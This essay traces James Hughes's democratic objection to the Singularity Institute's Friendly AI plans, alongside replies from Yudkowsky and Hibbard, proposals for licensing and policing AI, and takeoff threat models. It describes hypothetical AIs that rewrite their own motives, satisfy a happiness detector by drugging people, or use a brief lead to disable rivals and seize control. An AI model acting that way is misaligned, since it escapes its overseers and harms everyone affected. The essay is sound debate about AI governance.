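# James Hughes's democratic objection to Friendly AI plans, and the replies

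## Hughes, the Singularity Institute and the plan in dispute

James Hughes, an American sociologist and bioethicist, has argued since 2002 that the people planning a benevolent superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human one, left democracy out of the plan. He was criticising the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small American non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, its self-taught chief thinker, worked there on what he called Friendly AI, a superintelligence designed to keep its goals benevolent towards humans. Hughes objected that the Institute was leaving to a private team what should be decided through politics. Yudkowsky and others replied that he had ignored their technical arguments, that legislatures could not handle the problem, and that their machine would serve all of humanity.

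### Transhumanism and its factions

The dispute took place within the transhumanist movement, which holds that people may and should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. The movement in its present form began in southern California in the late 1980s, around the philosopher Max More and his Extropy Institute. More's followers, the Extropians, hoped that molecular machinery would give them indefinite lifespans and let them copy their minds into computers. They also expected the state to wither away and blamed regulation for the slow progress of medicine.

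European transhumanists wanted something more academic and less partisan. In the late 1990s the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA). Its members included socialists and liberals as well as libertarians, and Hughes was later its executive director.

The Singularitarians took their name from the Singularity, an idea that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge put forward in 1993. The Singularity is the period of change expected to follow the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Singularitarians expect it and think people should work to make it go well. The Singularity Institute grew out of this group. According to the magazine Maisonneuve (2010), in its early days it was little more than a mailing list read by a small number of futurists.

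### Democratic transhumanism

Hughes came to the debate from the left. His essay *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002), dated December 2002 and later revised, begins with the two lines along which people in industrial countries divided during the twentieth century. The economic line concerns welfare, trade unions, taxes and business regulation, and the cultural line concerns religion, nationalism, women's equality and civil liberties. People's opinions of trade unions are a good guide to their opinions of taxes but a poor guide to their opinions of sexual freedom.

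Hughes thought biotechnology was adding a third political axis, which he called biopolitics. Transhumanists are at one end, and at the other are the "bio-Luddites" (named after the English machine-breakers), who reject genetic engineering and longer lifespans as offences against the natural order. Bio-Luddites base citizenship on human DNA, while transhumanists base it on personhood, meaning feelings and consciousness in any kind of body. The three axes form a cube, and Wood (2010), in *top of the list the biggest impact*, an appreciation of Hughes's work, notes that each of its eight corners is a possible politics, including left-wing bio-Luddism and libertarian transhumanism. Hughes wanted to fill a nearly empty corner with what he called democratic transhumanism, the position that human enhancement should go together with social democracy, regulation and equal access. Its supporters later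 preferred the word technoprogressivism.

Hughes told the left, one of two audiences he had to win over, that technologies do not determine who holds power, and that the left's mission was "to assert democratic control and priorities over the development and implementation of technology". He was thinking mostly of cloning and embryo research, but the principle also applies to software.

Hughes offered libertarians arguments that a transhumanist could accept without first becoming a socialist. He argued that nanotechnology, genetic engineering and AI could each cause a catastrophe, by malice or by accident, and that no market can price such a risk. He asked what insurance policy covers the accidental destruction of the biosphere. Only governments could offer protection on that scale, he said, and he noted that Max More himself had come to a similar view. He also argued that the public will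 demand bans if it sees no credible regulator, or if it sees the rich buying healthier and cleverer children. For that reason he wanted national health insurance to pay for enhancement, and a guaranteed income for people who lose their jobs to automation. The insurance argument is a good one, but it shows only that a firm cannot carry the risk of destroying the biosphere. Much of the later dispute is about whether a government can avert that risk.

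Hughes's *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) made the case at book length, against both conservatives who feared the new technologies and enthusiasts who wanted no limits on them. The novelist Cory Doctorow, reviewing it in Boing Boing's *Humanist transhumanism* (2005), was delighted to find a transhumanism from outside the libertarian right. The libertarian reviewer in Reason's *Trans-Human Expressway* accused Hughes of "fetishizing democratic decision-making". Hughes wanted the United Nations to have powers of taxation, a standing army and agencies that would regulate technology worldwide. The reviewer objected that the United Nations had just voted for a resolution against some forms of human cloning, and that Germany, one of the social democracies Hughes admired, banned the creation of embryonic stem cell lines. The reviewer added that elected representatives had ordered the forced sterilisations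 of the American eugenics era. These examples weaken Hughes's case, because a majority with the power to make a technology safe also has the power to forbid it. Hughes replied that bans become more likely when transhumanists refuse all regulation, but this is a guess about public opinion.

Hughes was warier of machine minds than of enhanced humans or animals. He grounded rights in self-awareness, so a self-aware machine could in principle become a citizen. But Glenn (2005), in *Review of Citizen Cyborg*, quotes him as expecting self-aware machines to pose a greater threat to "organic people" than enhanced chimpanzees would, because machines are "far less certain of having capacities for empathy and morality". He wrote that the duty to recognise such minds would have to be weighed against the duty to protect existing organic citizens.

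In the book, Hughes also extended the idea of friendliness to humans. Hughes (2007) summed up the point in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, saying that superintelligent humans ought to be friendly as well as superintelligent robots, and that people with vast power need to be accountable. In the same talk, he called the Friendly AI project a good one and agreed with the Singularitarians that human-level machine intelligence was likely and probably very dangerous.

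It is harder to say how many transhumanists shared his politics. In the 2002 essay he wrote that most of them had been libertarians until very recently. His surveys of WTA members in 2003, 2005 and 2007, he reported, found that left-wing members outnumbered conservative and libertarian ones by two to one. In 2007, when the association had about 5,000 members, 16% of respondents called themselves technoprogressive, so many on the left had not adopted Hughes's label. A survey of the WTA is also a poor guide to the circle around the Singularity Institute. By his dating, he and Bostrom founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) in 2005 as a base for technoprogressive intellectuals. By Hughes's account, libertarians and Singularitarians campaigned in 2009 to take over the WTA's board, and pushed the left out.

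### The Institute's reasoning

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out the Institute's case at near-book length before Hughes began to criticise it. A program that can improve its own design can use each improvement to find the next one. It can also add hardware, and transistors are much faster than neurons. Yudkowsky therefore expected a "seed AI", a program designed to improve itself, to go from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability in weeks or even hours. This is a hard takeoff, a rise too fast for institutions to respond. In a slow takeoff, the rise takes months or years.

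Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff was the most likely outcome. He also thought designers should assume one even if they doubt it, just as an engineer builds a toll bridge to carry ten times the expected traffic. An AI that stays friendly when it has overwhelming power will also stay friendly when it runs the traffic lights, but the reverse may not hold. This is sensible advice about how safe to make an AI, but it doesn't show that a hard takeoff will happen or settle who should build the AI.

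In a hard takeoff, the first AI to improve itself past the human level would develop every technology within reach before anyone else could react. It would hold, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world", and so would in effect determine the future. This conclusion depends on the takeoff being hard. If the improvement takes years, rival projects can keep pace and somebody can switch off an early version that misbehaves. Yudkowsky himself advised designers not to rely on certain milder assumptions, including that an AI would have to cooperate with humans because it lives inside the existing economy and balance of power.

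If one system will hold that much power, its goals matter more than anything else about it. It could kill people without hating them. In Maisonneuve's illustration, a superintelligence whose only aim is to make paperclips takes apart everything nearby for material, including people. Yudkowsky rejected restraints as a solution, because any restraint that relies on the AI being dull or misinformed fails once the AI is neither. The AI therefore has to want to be friendly, and to keep wanting it each time it rewrites itself. Hughes doubted that it would, since motivations drift and a computer will be able to edit its own. A machine that took thirty years to outgrow its makers would need good goals just as much, but in a hard takeoff the makers get only one attempt and must avoid even a single irrecoverable mistake.

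Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that nothing with absolute power could count as friendly. He argued that humans are wise to stop each other from gathering too much power because they evolved a tendency to abuse it. An AI without that evolutionary history need not share the tendency, and could have absolute physical power without ever exercising the social power of a dictator. He considered a "Sysop Scenario" likely, in which the AI becomes a kind of operating system for all the matter in human space. It would make it impossible to kill, harm or alter anyone without permission, and would otherwise leave people alone. Everyone alive would choose between staying on Earth and moving into a computer with a six-billionth share of the Solar System. The shares would be equal, but people would not vote on the division. The AI would adopt this arrangement only if it turned out to be the best way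 of serving people's wishes, not because the programmers had decreed it.

The Institute thought the goals should be designed by researchers who understood the problem, so it started its own project and urged other projects to adopt its methods. Yudkowsky had considered giving the job to Congress, but expected the result to be useless. He thought a committee would enforce whatever sounded plausible to it, most probably unbreakable commands like the robot laws in Isaac Asimov's stories, which he considered entirely the wrong approach. He argued that a review board would do good only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and that it would impose its mistakes on all the other projects. He also argued that a court could not tell whether a project had complied. A law can make programmers write code that looks well organised but cannot make them understand good organisation,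 and he thought the same would be true of friendliness.

He had no more hope of a ban, which the computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed in 2000. He expected computing power to keep getting cheaper, bringing AI within reach of states that ignored the ban, then of factions, and finally of a lone hacker. He thought delay wouldn't help either, because cheap computing lowers the skill needed to build an AI but not the skill needed to work out how to make one friendly. He therefore concluded that the best time to build Friendly AI was soon after AI of any kind became feasible.

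These objections to governments are as strong or as weak if AI develops over decades as they are in a hard takeoff. A hard takeoff would defeat a government that waits to see what happens, but against a government that acts beforehand, Yudkowsky offered only his low opinion of committees and his doubts about enforcement. His alternative relied on the most advanced projects having the brightest people, and on those people being the most likely to get friendliness right. Yet he conceded that once computing power became plentiful enough for crude methods to work, a project that skipped the safety work would win the race, and that humanity might then survive ten competing first-rank projects "but not a hundred". Bright researchers don't solve the problem of getting rivals to hold back together, which is ordinarily a job for politics. Hibbard, another critic of the Institute, called its failure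 to see the importance of the political process "a fundamental error" in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003).

In 2006, Hughes and Hanson debated by email a future in which copies of human minds flood the labour market and the economy doubles every couple of weeks. Hughes wrote that a rapid takeoff would be "both dangerous and anti-democratic", and that transhumanists should say so and work out policies to prevent it, or to slow it down if it starts. He saw the prospect of such speed as a reason to bring in regulators, while Yudkowsky saw it as a reason to get the design right first.

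Hughes and Yudkowsky might have agreed on one principle. Yudkowsky did not want his own theory written into law, partly because "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" works badly as a social process. Hughes's complaint about the Institute is close to the same objection.

The dispute that followed concerned three questions. The first was whether the plan neglects politics. Hughes charged in 2002 that it did, likening belief in the Singularity to millennialism, the expectation that a perfect world will sweep the present one away. The second was whether governments could do better, for instance by licensing and policing powerful AI, as he proposed in 2007. The third was whether the engineers' machine would rule legitimately if they succeeded. Hughes said in 2010 that it would not, in a criticism of Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on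 what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together.

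## The 2002 exchange on whether the Singularity replaces politics

Hughes first made the charge in *The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002), a paper mainly about the Extropians that he had drafted for an academic conference in November 2001. He argued that transhumanists had to give up their libertarian roots if they wanted public support. He used the Singularity to explain why Extropians dismissed talk of catastrophe. He thought they expected a technological version of the Rapture, the moment when some Protestants believe God will rescue the faithful from a doomed world. The idea appealed to libertarians, he wrote, because, like the Second Coming, "it does not require any specific collective action". On this view, a technically skilled elite would rise and everybody else would most likely die, so the best insurance was to work alone at staying on the cutting edge.

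### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*, posted to a transhumanist mailing list on 6 January 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) answered Hughes's passage on the Singularity almost line by line. He most disliked the comparison with religion. People who expect the Singularity give technical reasons for it, and he thought a critic must show that those reasons fail before attributing the belief to religious fervour. People had always wanted to fly and had told stories about winged angels, and the Wright brothers still managed to fly. He thought the wish to live forever might also be fulfilled. In his view, wanting to change the whole world for the better is a sign of millennialism only if the change is not feasible, and Hughes had not argued that it was infeasible.

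Yudkowsky was right about this, because people's reasons for liking an idea are weak evidence of whether it is true, and Hughes had offered no argument about self-improving programs. But someone could have excellent technical grounds for expecting superintelligence and still neglect politics, so the reply does not answer the political half of Hughes's complaint.

Hughes had cited John Bozeman's work on technological millenarianism to support his claim that the Singularity has religious roots. Yudkowsky looked it up and reported that Bozeman gave no evidence of a connection and mentioned the Singularity only in passing, in a paper about other ideas that Bozeman considered millenarian.

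Yudkowsky also thought Hughes had misidentified the people he was criticizing. Hughes had described the Singularity as an abrupt break in social life caused by several technologies at once. Yudkowsky said that neither the Institute nor Vinge used the word that way. He said the people who cared most about the Singularity were a separate group from the Extropians and included progressives such as the novelist Damien Broderick and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The March 2002 version of Hughes's own paper supports this description of Broderick, whom Hughes praised for wanting a guaranteed income once automation had destroyed people's jobs. In response to the charge of dismissing the dangers, Yudkowsky claimed to have been the most worried participant in an earlier debate about runaway nanomachines.

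He answered the remark about collective action by asking what people were doing at the Singularity Institute, "knitting sweaters?" He denied that they were planning for the survival of an elite, and pointed to the Institute's published principles and to *Creating Friendly AI*, with its equal shares for everyone. He could think of only two people who had proposed to get through the Singularity on their own. He said such people soon ended up on the margins of the community because they had no interest in acting as a group.

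The joke about sweaters rebuts what Hughes had literally written. The Institute's staff had organised themselves, raised money and set to work, which people who expected a better world to arrive unaided would not have done. But a handful of people who agree with each other can act collectively without answering to anybody else, as any private company does. If Hughes's complaint was that the public would have no say, Yudkowsky had not answered it, though Hughes had not put it that way.

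Yudkowsky did not defend free markets either. He said he was there only to handle the Singularity, and he called Hughes's habit of treating politics as a contest between friends and enemies of liberalism "appallingly parochial". Another message headed *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism* defended free markets, arguing that anyone who rejects libertarianism must think society has the right to limit even harmless enhancements.

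### Hughes's revision

Hughes revised the paper in March as *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, which described belief in the Singularity as "uniquely grounded in rational, scientific argument" among millenarian movements. In January he had attributed the idea itself to the millenarian impulse, but now he attributed only part of its popularity to that impulse. This was a large concession, since an idea can appeal to religious feeling and still be correct. Hughes did not say whether Yudkowsky had persuaded him. He kept the citation of Bozeman, the remark about collective action and the prediction about the elite.

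He also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom he identified as a member of the Extropians' board. Moravec had said that it doesn't matter what people do, because they will be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". This is as callous and fatalistic as anything Hughes had alleged, but it is evidence about Moravec's views, and Yudkowsky had written the opposite.

Hughes also had figures from a poll of Extropians in February and March 2002. Of the respondents, 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists. Only 21% expected steady progress without some single upheaval, and the average date given for the upheaval was 2017. These figures support his claims about the Extropians' politics and expectations. He had less evidence for calling believers alienated and relatively powerless. While 30% earned less than $10,000 a year, 24% earned $100,000 or more, and he supposed that many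 of the poorest were students. Students and high earners on a mailing list could believe in the Singularity for many different reasons.

Hughes wanted "publicly accountable state regulation" instead of faith in the Singularity because regulation reassures the public, a reason he gave again that December in *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*. He thought it would slow innovation at first and help it later. This is sensible, but it is about winning public consent to ordinary technologies. The Institute was worried about a machine that nobody could switch off, and public consent would not make such a machine safer.

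### Four biases

*Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats* (Hughes, 2008), a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, contains a theory of bias based on the comparison with religion. Hughes began with differences among Christians over what people can do about the end of the world. Premillennialists, who expect things to get much worse until Christ returns, generally think nobody can influence the timing. Postmillennialists think people must first accomplish certain things themselves. He found the same range of attitudes in Buddhist and Marxist movements, and among people who expect the Singularity.

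Hughes drew four biases from this history. The utopian bias is undue optimism about where events are heading, and the apocalyptic bias is undue pessimism. The fatalist bias is the belief that nothing people do can affect the outcome. The messianic bias is the conviction that particular individuals, groups or projects have a unique role in bringing about the perfect world. He claimed that all four lead people to underestimate what collective action can achieve. Even messianists, who do act, seek public approval of their mission rather than popular support for a policy. He warned that people who find politics too slow or uncertain may come to accept authoritarian leaders who promise quick and decisive action.

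These categories cover most people. Expecting the Singularity to go well can look utopian, expecting it to go badly apocalyptic, doing nothing about it fatalist, and founding an institute messianic. Hughes knew that the labels prove nothing by themselves. He granted that fear was entirely warranted during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, that individuals such as Gandhi, Einstein or Hitler sometimes do have a unique role in history, and that humanity would be powerless against some cosmic disasters. He also said he was not judging the evidence for catastrophic risks.

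With those concessions, the charge of messianism cannot refute the Institute's plan. If a hard takeoff happens, whoever builds the first superintelligence will have a unique role, and saying so is not delusional. The theory is more useful as a prompt to check one's reasoning. Hughes asked people who worry about catastrophe to look for alternatives they have ignored, and always to ask how political action could change the outcome. Yudkowsky had asked that question in 2001 and rejected every political answer he considered. Critics still have to address his reasons, which may be poor.

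Yudkowsky's chapter comes directly after Hughes's in the book and is also about bias, but it draws on psychological research instead of the history of religion. One of his conclusions is that people may well underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody has ever seen it happen, just as people who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they have recently seen as the worst they need to worry about. Hughes's chapter gives a reason to discount warnings of extinction and Yudkowsky's gives a reason to take them more seriously, so readers of both still have to examine the warnings themselves.

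Hughes wanted to keep some millennial feeling because he thought it could push reluctant institutions to act. His best example was the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Old software recorded years with two digits, and in the late 1990s writers warned that computers running power plants and air traffic control would mistake 2000 for 1900 and fail. Some people stockpiled food and guns. Hundreds of thousands of engineers learned forgotten programming languages to rewrite the code, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars. The day passed quietly, and many analysts credited the preparations, though Hughes noted that people still dispute how necessary they were.

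The example fits poorly with his claim that apocalyptic thinkers undervalue collective action, since their alarm helped to produce it here. It is also a much easier case than AI. Engineers knew what the fault was, how to fix it and exactly when they had to finish, and every company had a selfish reason to repair its own machines. Nobody knew how to make a superintelligence friendly or when one would appear, and a careless project could ruin everyone, including those who had been careful.

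Hughes's other examples are less encouraging about governments. After the attacks of September 2001, he wrote, the Bush administration put more effort into preventing bioterrorism than into preventing pandemic flu, which was likelier and could kill more people. He thought apocalyptic fears were arguably part of the reason. He also described a 2005 joint statement by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy, which condemned the publication of the 1918 flu virus's genome and called for a new Manhattan Project against biological threats. So at least one leading Singularitarian, Kurzweil, wanted public action on a very large scale, even if he distrusted regulators.

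### From fatalism to messianism

By 2012 Hughes had a fuller explanation of why the Singularity appeals to libertarians. They think technology develops by its own momentum, so nobody has to organise to bring the Singularity about. They also think governments are too slow and stupid to prevent a disaster. So, in their view, only small groups of programmers trying to build a friendly machine can make a difference.

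This describes the Institute much better than the 2002 paper did, and Yudkowsky did have a low opinion of governments. But the accusation in 2002 was that believers were too passive, and ten years later it was that they were too sure of their own importance. If a group that does nothing is fatalist and a group that acts privately is messianic, the only way to avoid both labels is to take part in public politics. That is a fair demand if public politics can prevent the disaster. Yudkowsky thought it could not, and an account of his psychology can't show whether he was right.

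In 2012 Hughes also recalled his 2008 chapter as classing Yudkowsky and the Institute as messianic and calling their project a form of magical thinking. The printed chapter does neither. It discusses Vinge, Kurzweil and Moravec, but doesn't name Yudkowsky or the Institute in the text or the references. Hughes may have had them in mind, since they fit his definition of the messianic bias well enough, or he may have been remembering a longer draft. Either way, readers of the book did not learn that his accusation was aimed at Yudkowsky, who wrote the next chapter.

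He had been blunter in private. In July 2010 he complained on an IEET mailing list that some people around the Institute thought AI had about a 75% chance of destroying humanity, yet gave standing ovations to optimists who were racing to build it. If they believed their own figure, he wrote, they should be waging a desperate political and military struggle to stop the research. This is a better argument than the one about the Rapture, because Hughes takes the belief seriously and considers what should follow from it. One person who shared the 75% estimate replied that a permanent ban would fail, so research on friendliness was the better bet. Others thought a serious global ban might delay the danger by ten years, but doubted that governments would agree to one until the danger was too close for a ban to help. The complaint also fits badly with Hughes's 2008 chapter, where he warned that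 people who believe humanity's future is at stake are apt to turn violent.

### Peter Thiel and the 2009 board election

Hughes thought that money had also helped the Singularitarians. He wrote in 2012 that the Institute's main backer was Peter Thiel, the billionaire co-founder of PayPal, whom he described as an anarcho-capitalist. Thiel also funded plans to build independent floating cities and a campaign group supporting the libertarian politician Ron Paul. The WTA had just renamed itself Humanity+ at the time of the 2009 contest for its board. According to Hughes, the winners replaced the left with allies such as Patri Friedman, a leader of the floating-cities movement, and came to dominate transhumanism with Thiel's money.

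Thiel did support the Institute. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates his arrival as a donor to between 2004 and 2009, and Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* lists $100,000 in matching funds in February 2006 and more than $1.6 million in all. If those dates are right, he came too late to account for the Institute's ideas, which were in print by 2001. His aims also differed from the Institute's. *EA as Antichrist*, an essay on Thiel's later thinking, presents him as willing to accept more risk from new technology for the sake of growth, and as more afraid of world government than of AI. His wish to speed up technology makes him an odd patron for researchers who expect it to kill everyone, though his fear of world government does support Hughes's view of his politics.

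The election looks less like a purge than Hughes suggested. Every dues-paying member could stand and vote, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *January 2009 Humanity+ (WTA) Board Elections* (2008). Friedman won a seat, as the association reported in *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009), but the other seven winners included George Dvorsky, Ben Goertzel, Mike LaTorra and Mike Treder, all of whom Hughes's own organisation, the IEET, counted among its people a year later. A message forwarded by Clement in *Alex Lightman Appointed Executive Director of Humanity+* (2009) shows that Hughes was still sending out Humanity+ press releases in August 2009.

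The real break came in January 2010. The IEET (2010) announced that Hughes, Bostrom, Dvorsky and Treder were "stepping down" after eight years, and that Goertzel would chair the board. *MTA Affiliation and Unaffiliation with Humanity+* (2010), written from inside the Mormon association, also reports that Hughes and Bostrom chose not to continue. These polite notices don't rule out pressure, since people sometimes resign because they have lost. But a few months later Humanity+ ended its affiliation with several groups, including both the IEET and the Singularity Institute, which would be strange if Singularitarians had captured the board.

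Hughes's opponents also had grievances. During the voting, the longevity blog Fight Aging!, in *Humanity+ Board Elections Underway*, complained that the organisation gave too much thought to policy, government and control, and asked for more freedom and "suitably outrageous extremes". Hughes acknowledged in a footnote that some Extropians had suspected since the first draft of the 2002 paper that he wanted to turn the WTA into a vehicle for the left. The left had already formed a separate organisation. The IEET (2016) recalled that its founders, partly to limit the infighting, brought together transhumanists who agreed that governments should exist and be democratic.

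### Hughes and the TESCREAL debate

Critics have since turned Hughes's kind of argument on transhumanism as a whole. They use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism and four related movements, including effective altruism, and accuse them of sharing roots in eugenics and hopes of a technological paradise. In a 2023 essay, Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh called this a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together contradictory philosophies. Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint in 2002, when he told Hughes that his criticisms of the Extropians actually applied to somebody else. The essay *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces the critics' own talk of millenarianism to Christian theology of the early and middle twentieth century. Almost any hope for the future has religious origins, so arguments shouldn't rely much on them.

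Hughes has not taken back his political criticism, however. When he and Sennesh appeared on the left-wing podcast Bungacast (*Are We Living in Fast Times*, 2025), the topics included the faults of the TESCREAL label, the limits of "bourgeois futurism", and possible alternatives to it. He now objects when others treat the whole movement as one creed, but he still seems to want a futurism with different politics from the Singularitarians'.

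## The 2007 proposal to license and police powerful AI

On 8 September 2007, Hughes explained what his politics would mean for AI in a talk at the Singularity Summit, the Institute's own conference. He warned his audience that he might sound a little like Darth Vader. Hibbard (2006), in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, had complained that nobody at the previous summit was going to argue for regulating intelligent machines, and named Hughes as the obvious choice.

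### Hughes's measures

Hughes praised the Friendly AI project but doubted it would be enough. He illustrated how an AI's motives might drift with a cartoon of a robot that swears on Wikipedia's entry for "honor" not to kill anyone, then slips away to edit the entry. He said people who feared a catastrophe should work on arms control, diplomacy and international policing, and called it magical thinking to expect "three guys in their shorts in some AI computer lab" to solve the world's problems. When he later remembered making that accusation in his 2008 chapter, he may have been thinking of this talk.

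As a first measure, Hughes wanted governments and security firms, which already tracked viruses, to develop detectors and countermeasures for machine intelligence with a will of its own. He had looked for security experts who were thinking about this and found very few. The news that week was full of the Storm Worm, a program that had taken over as many as two million computers and attacked researchers who tried to examine it. Hughes thought software could do a great deal of damage even if it was no smarter than a cockroach.

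He also wanted international agreements. His example was the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, under which some 40 countries restrict trade in weapons and in goods with both civilian and military uses. By his account, these goods included supercomputers and some kinds of software. He wanted futurists to talk to the officials who write such rules. The arrangement shows that governments can agree to control dangerous software, but export rules apply only to what crosses a border, so a company could still build a dangerous AI in its own country.

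Hughes admitted that an international police force looking for rogue AI would probably need AI of its own, somehow kept loyal to human institutions. He compared the problem to a soldier trying to control an elephant on a battlefield, and said it might be impossible to build powerful enough security systems. This difficulty is more serious than he suggested, because the police AI would be another danger unless someone knew how to make a powerful AI loyal, and knowing that would already solve much of the Institute's problem. Hughes's plan therefore depended on the success of research like the Institute's, at least for machines strong enough to catch the others.

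Hughes hoped that human enhancement would keep people ahead of AI, since we know roughly how human minds work and some of them are already friendly. He expected Singularitarians to object that an AI could reach godhood in 3.5 seconds. If so, he said, people should discuss how to prevent that. He also expected machines to replace most human labour by the middle of the century, and wanted a social wage funded by what the robots produced. The wage would not make AI safer, but Hughes thought that people with a stake in automation would be less likely to turn against it.

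Hughes's last proposal was to license the users of dangerous AI. Drivers need a licence to show that they know what they are doing, and he asked why users of an equally dangerous AI should not. His abstract also applied the rule to machine minds. They could vote and own property if they could understand and obey the obligations of a democracy, but they would need a licence for capacities as dangerous as weapons or cars. Accountable democratic government would control anything comparable to a bomb. He said that perhaps only states should own superintelligences above a certain level, and that perhaps some technology should be banned. He thought there might be situations in which it was not "better to be dead than to delay the Singularity".

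He offered this as a thought for discussion and did not say where the level would be or what the test would involve. Examiners can license drivers because they have seen a lot of good and bad driving, but nobody had seen a superintelligence. Four years earlier, Yudkowsky had asked another advocate of regulation for the same details.

### The 2003 argument over an enforceable rule

That advocate was Bill Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin and had his own theory of safe AI. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had expected any rules from Congress to be "completely unworkable" and had trusted the brightest researchers instead. Hibbard replied in May 2003 that rich organisations, not researchers, would choose the goals of the largest AIs. He argued that researchers' ideas would be published, sold or seized, and that these organisations would own the most powerful machines, which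 would be five-billion-dollar computers. Companies would build AIs for profit, and governments for political and military power. He thought only a mass movement, acting through elected government, could force these organisations to protect everybody's interests.

Yudkowsky answered the next day that "there is nothing to fight over". He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI the values he chose would also know how to give it values that represented humanity fairly, while someone without that knowledge would destroy himself and everyone else, whatever he had meant the AI to do. He therefore worried far more about mistakes than about greed. He also denied that government workers could tell whether a design was safe by looking at it.

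The argument about mistakes is strong, because even a greedy company doesn't want to be killed by its own machine. But to dismiss greed altogether, Yudkowsky had to assume that anyone skilled enough to build a Friendly AI would be too decent to use it selfishly. He said he found the alternative hard to believe. Hibbard thought history showed the opposite. A public asked to accept the result would want more than one researcher's opinion of the others. Yudkowsky conceded that he might regard the whole matter as ordinary politics if AIs could not improve themselves rapidly and officials could understand the choices that voters disagreed about.

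Hibbard pointed to nuclear power, where the public expects government workers to judge complicated designs. Yudkowsky then asked him to name one specific, enforceable rule that would improve the odds, which he said no previous advocate of regulation had been able to do. Hibbard admitted that he had no experience of law enforcement, but he produced a draft on 29 May. Under it, any machine that learned and could perform more than a certain number of operations per second would have to start with human happiness as its only goal. He guessed that the threshold should be about 10<sup>15</sup>. Experts would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the AI would try to produce more of it.

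He had two plans for enforcement. In the stricter one, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could build powerful AI. Powerful chips would stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate, the police would recruit informers, and an international agency would carry out inspections, as one already did for nuclear materials. The milder plan would also license private projects, but it would place inspectors in the design teams and put the burden of proof on the designers.

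Yudkowsky objected to the goal because a machine rewarded for detecting happy faces could drug everybody, or replace them with enormous numbers of tiny smiling mannequins. It would appear to work until it was strong enough to do this. Hibbard replied that a truly intelligent machine would learn that human happiness comes from family, freedom, friends and useful work. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument, because an AI can understand what makes people happy and still pursue whatever satisfies its detector. The law would have required a dangerous design, much as he had predicted laws in general would.

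His objection doesn't apply to the other half of the draft, because inspectors can count chips without knowing what goals an AI should have. The weakness of that half was its numerical threshold. Hibbard expected chips to stop improving at around 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second, but a single top AI chip of the early 2020s can do about a thousand times as many, enough to reach his threshold by itself. A legal limit of this kind has to be revised repeatedly.

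In the same reply Yudkowsky wrote that democracy had "known bugs", which would kill people when democracies dealt with the Singularity. Winning an election makes politicians trust their own judgement more without improving it, and he wrote that "Congress is not capable of understanding how little it knows". Hibbard took this as contempt for ordinary people and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Institute. But Yudkowsky was making a claim about competence, and a legislature can have the right to decide a question and still get it wrong. Unelected people can be overconfident too, though, and voters cannot remove a private laboratory when it errs.

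Hibbard and Hughes both wanted regulation, but Hibbard wanted the law to fix an AI's goals, while Hughes wanted licences to depend on how dangerous its abilities were. Hibbard also thought that a ban was technically impossible and that regulation would be counterproductive until machines showed real intelligence, which he expected to take decades. Hughes was willing to consider a ban and wanted preparations to start at once.

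### Local and majoritarian strategies

The year before Hughes's talk, Hibbard (2006) asked in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* how the Institute's design could be enforced without governments, unless the Institute meant to build the first AI and take over the world before governments could react. Yudkowsky came closest to answering in his other chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which is about AI.

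He divided plans for reducing a risk by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even a small group defects, and he thought such strategies unworkable. A majoritarian strategy needs most of some large group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the countries in the United Nations. It sometimes works if its supporters have decades to work and some luck. A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place. He thought local strategies were usually the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but much easier than changing world politics.

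A majoritarian strategy can work for AI only if the first AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones. Yudkowsky said that in such a world laws could help, for example by requiring researchers to publish their plans for keeping an AI friendly, or by punishing those whose AIs did damage. Some mistakes would still happen, but humanity would survive them.

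He thought it more likely that even a tiny lead could be decisive. In one of his examples, the winner learns how proteins fold three days before its competitor, develops nanotechnology six hours before it, and uses those six hours to disable the competitor's research. In that case, somebody has to get Friendly AI right only once, but on the first try. He thought this extremely difficult, but at least a single team could attempt it.

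Yudkowsky is less hostile to politics in the chapter than in his messages of 2003. He wrote that if no sharp jump in intelligence occurred, it should be possible to switch to making a majority of AIs friendly. He would not campaign for limits on supercomputers, but he wouldn't put much effort into fighting them, since he didn't expect the "good guys" to need supercomputers. He insisted, though, that people cannot choose, by voting or otherwise, whether a single defector can destroy everyone, because that is "a natural feature of the design space".

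This answers Hughes only if the Institute's estimate of the danger is right. It also doesn't address consent. A local strategy doesn't need the agreement of anyone outside the team, which made it attractive to Yudkowsky and was the reason Hughes objected to it.

### One licensing rule and two takeoffs

A single rule shows how much the two men's cases depend on speed. Suppose a country requires a licence to run any AI above a certain level of ability. Inspectors have ninety days to test each system and can order its owner to switch it off.

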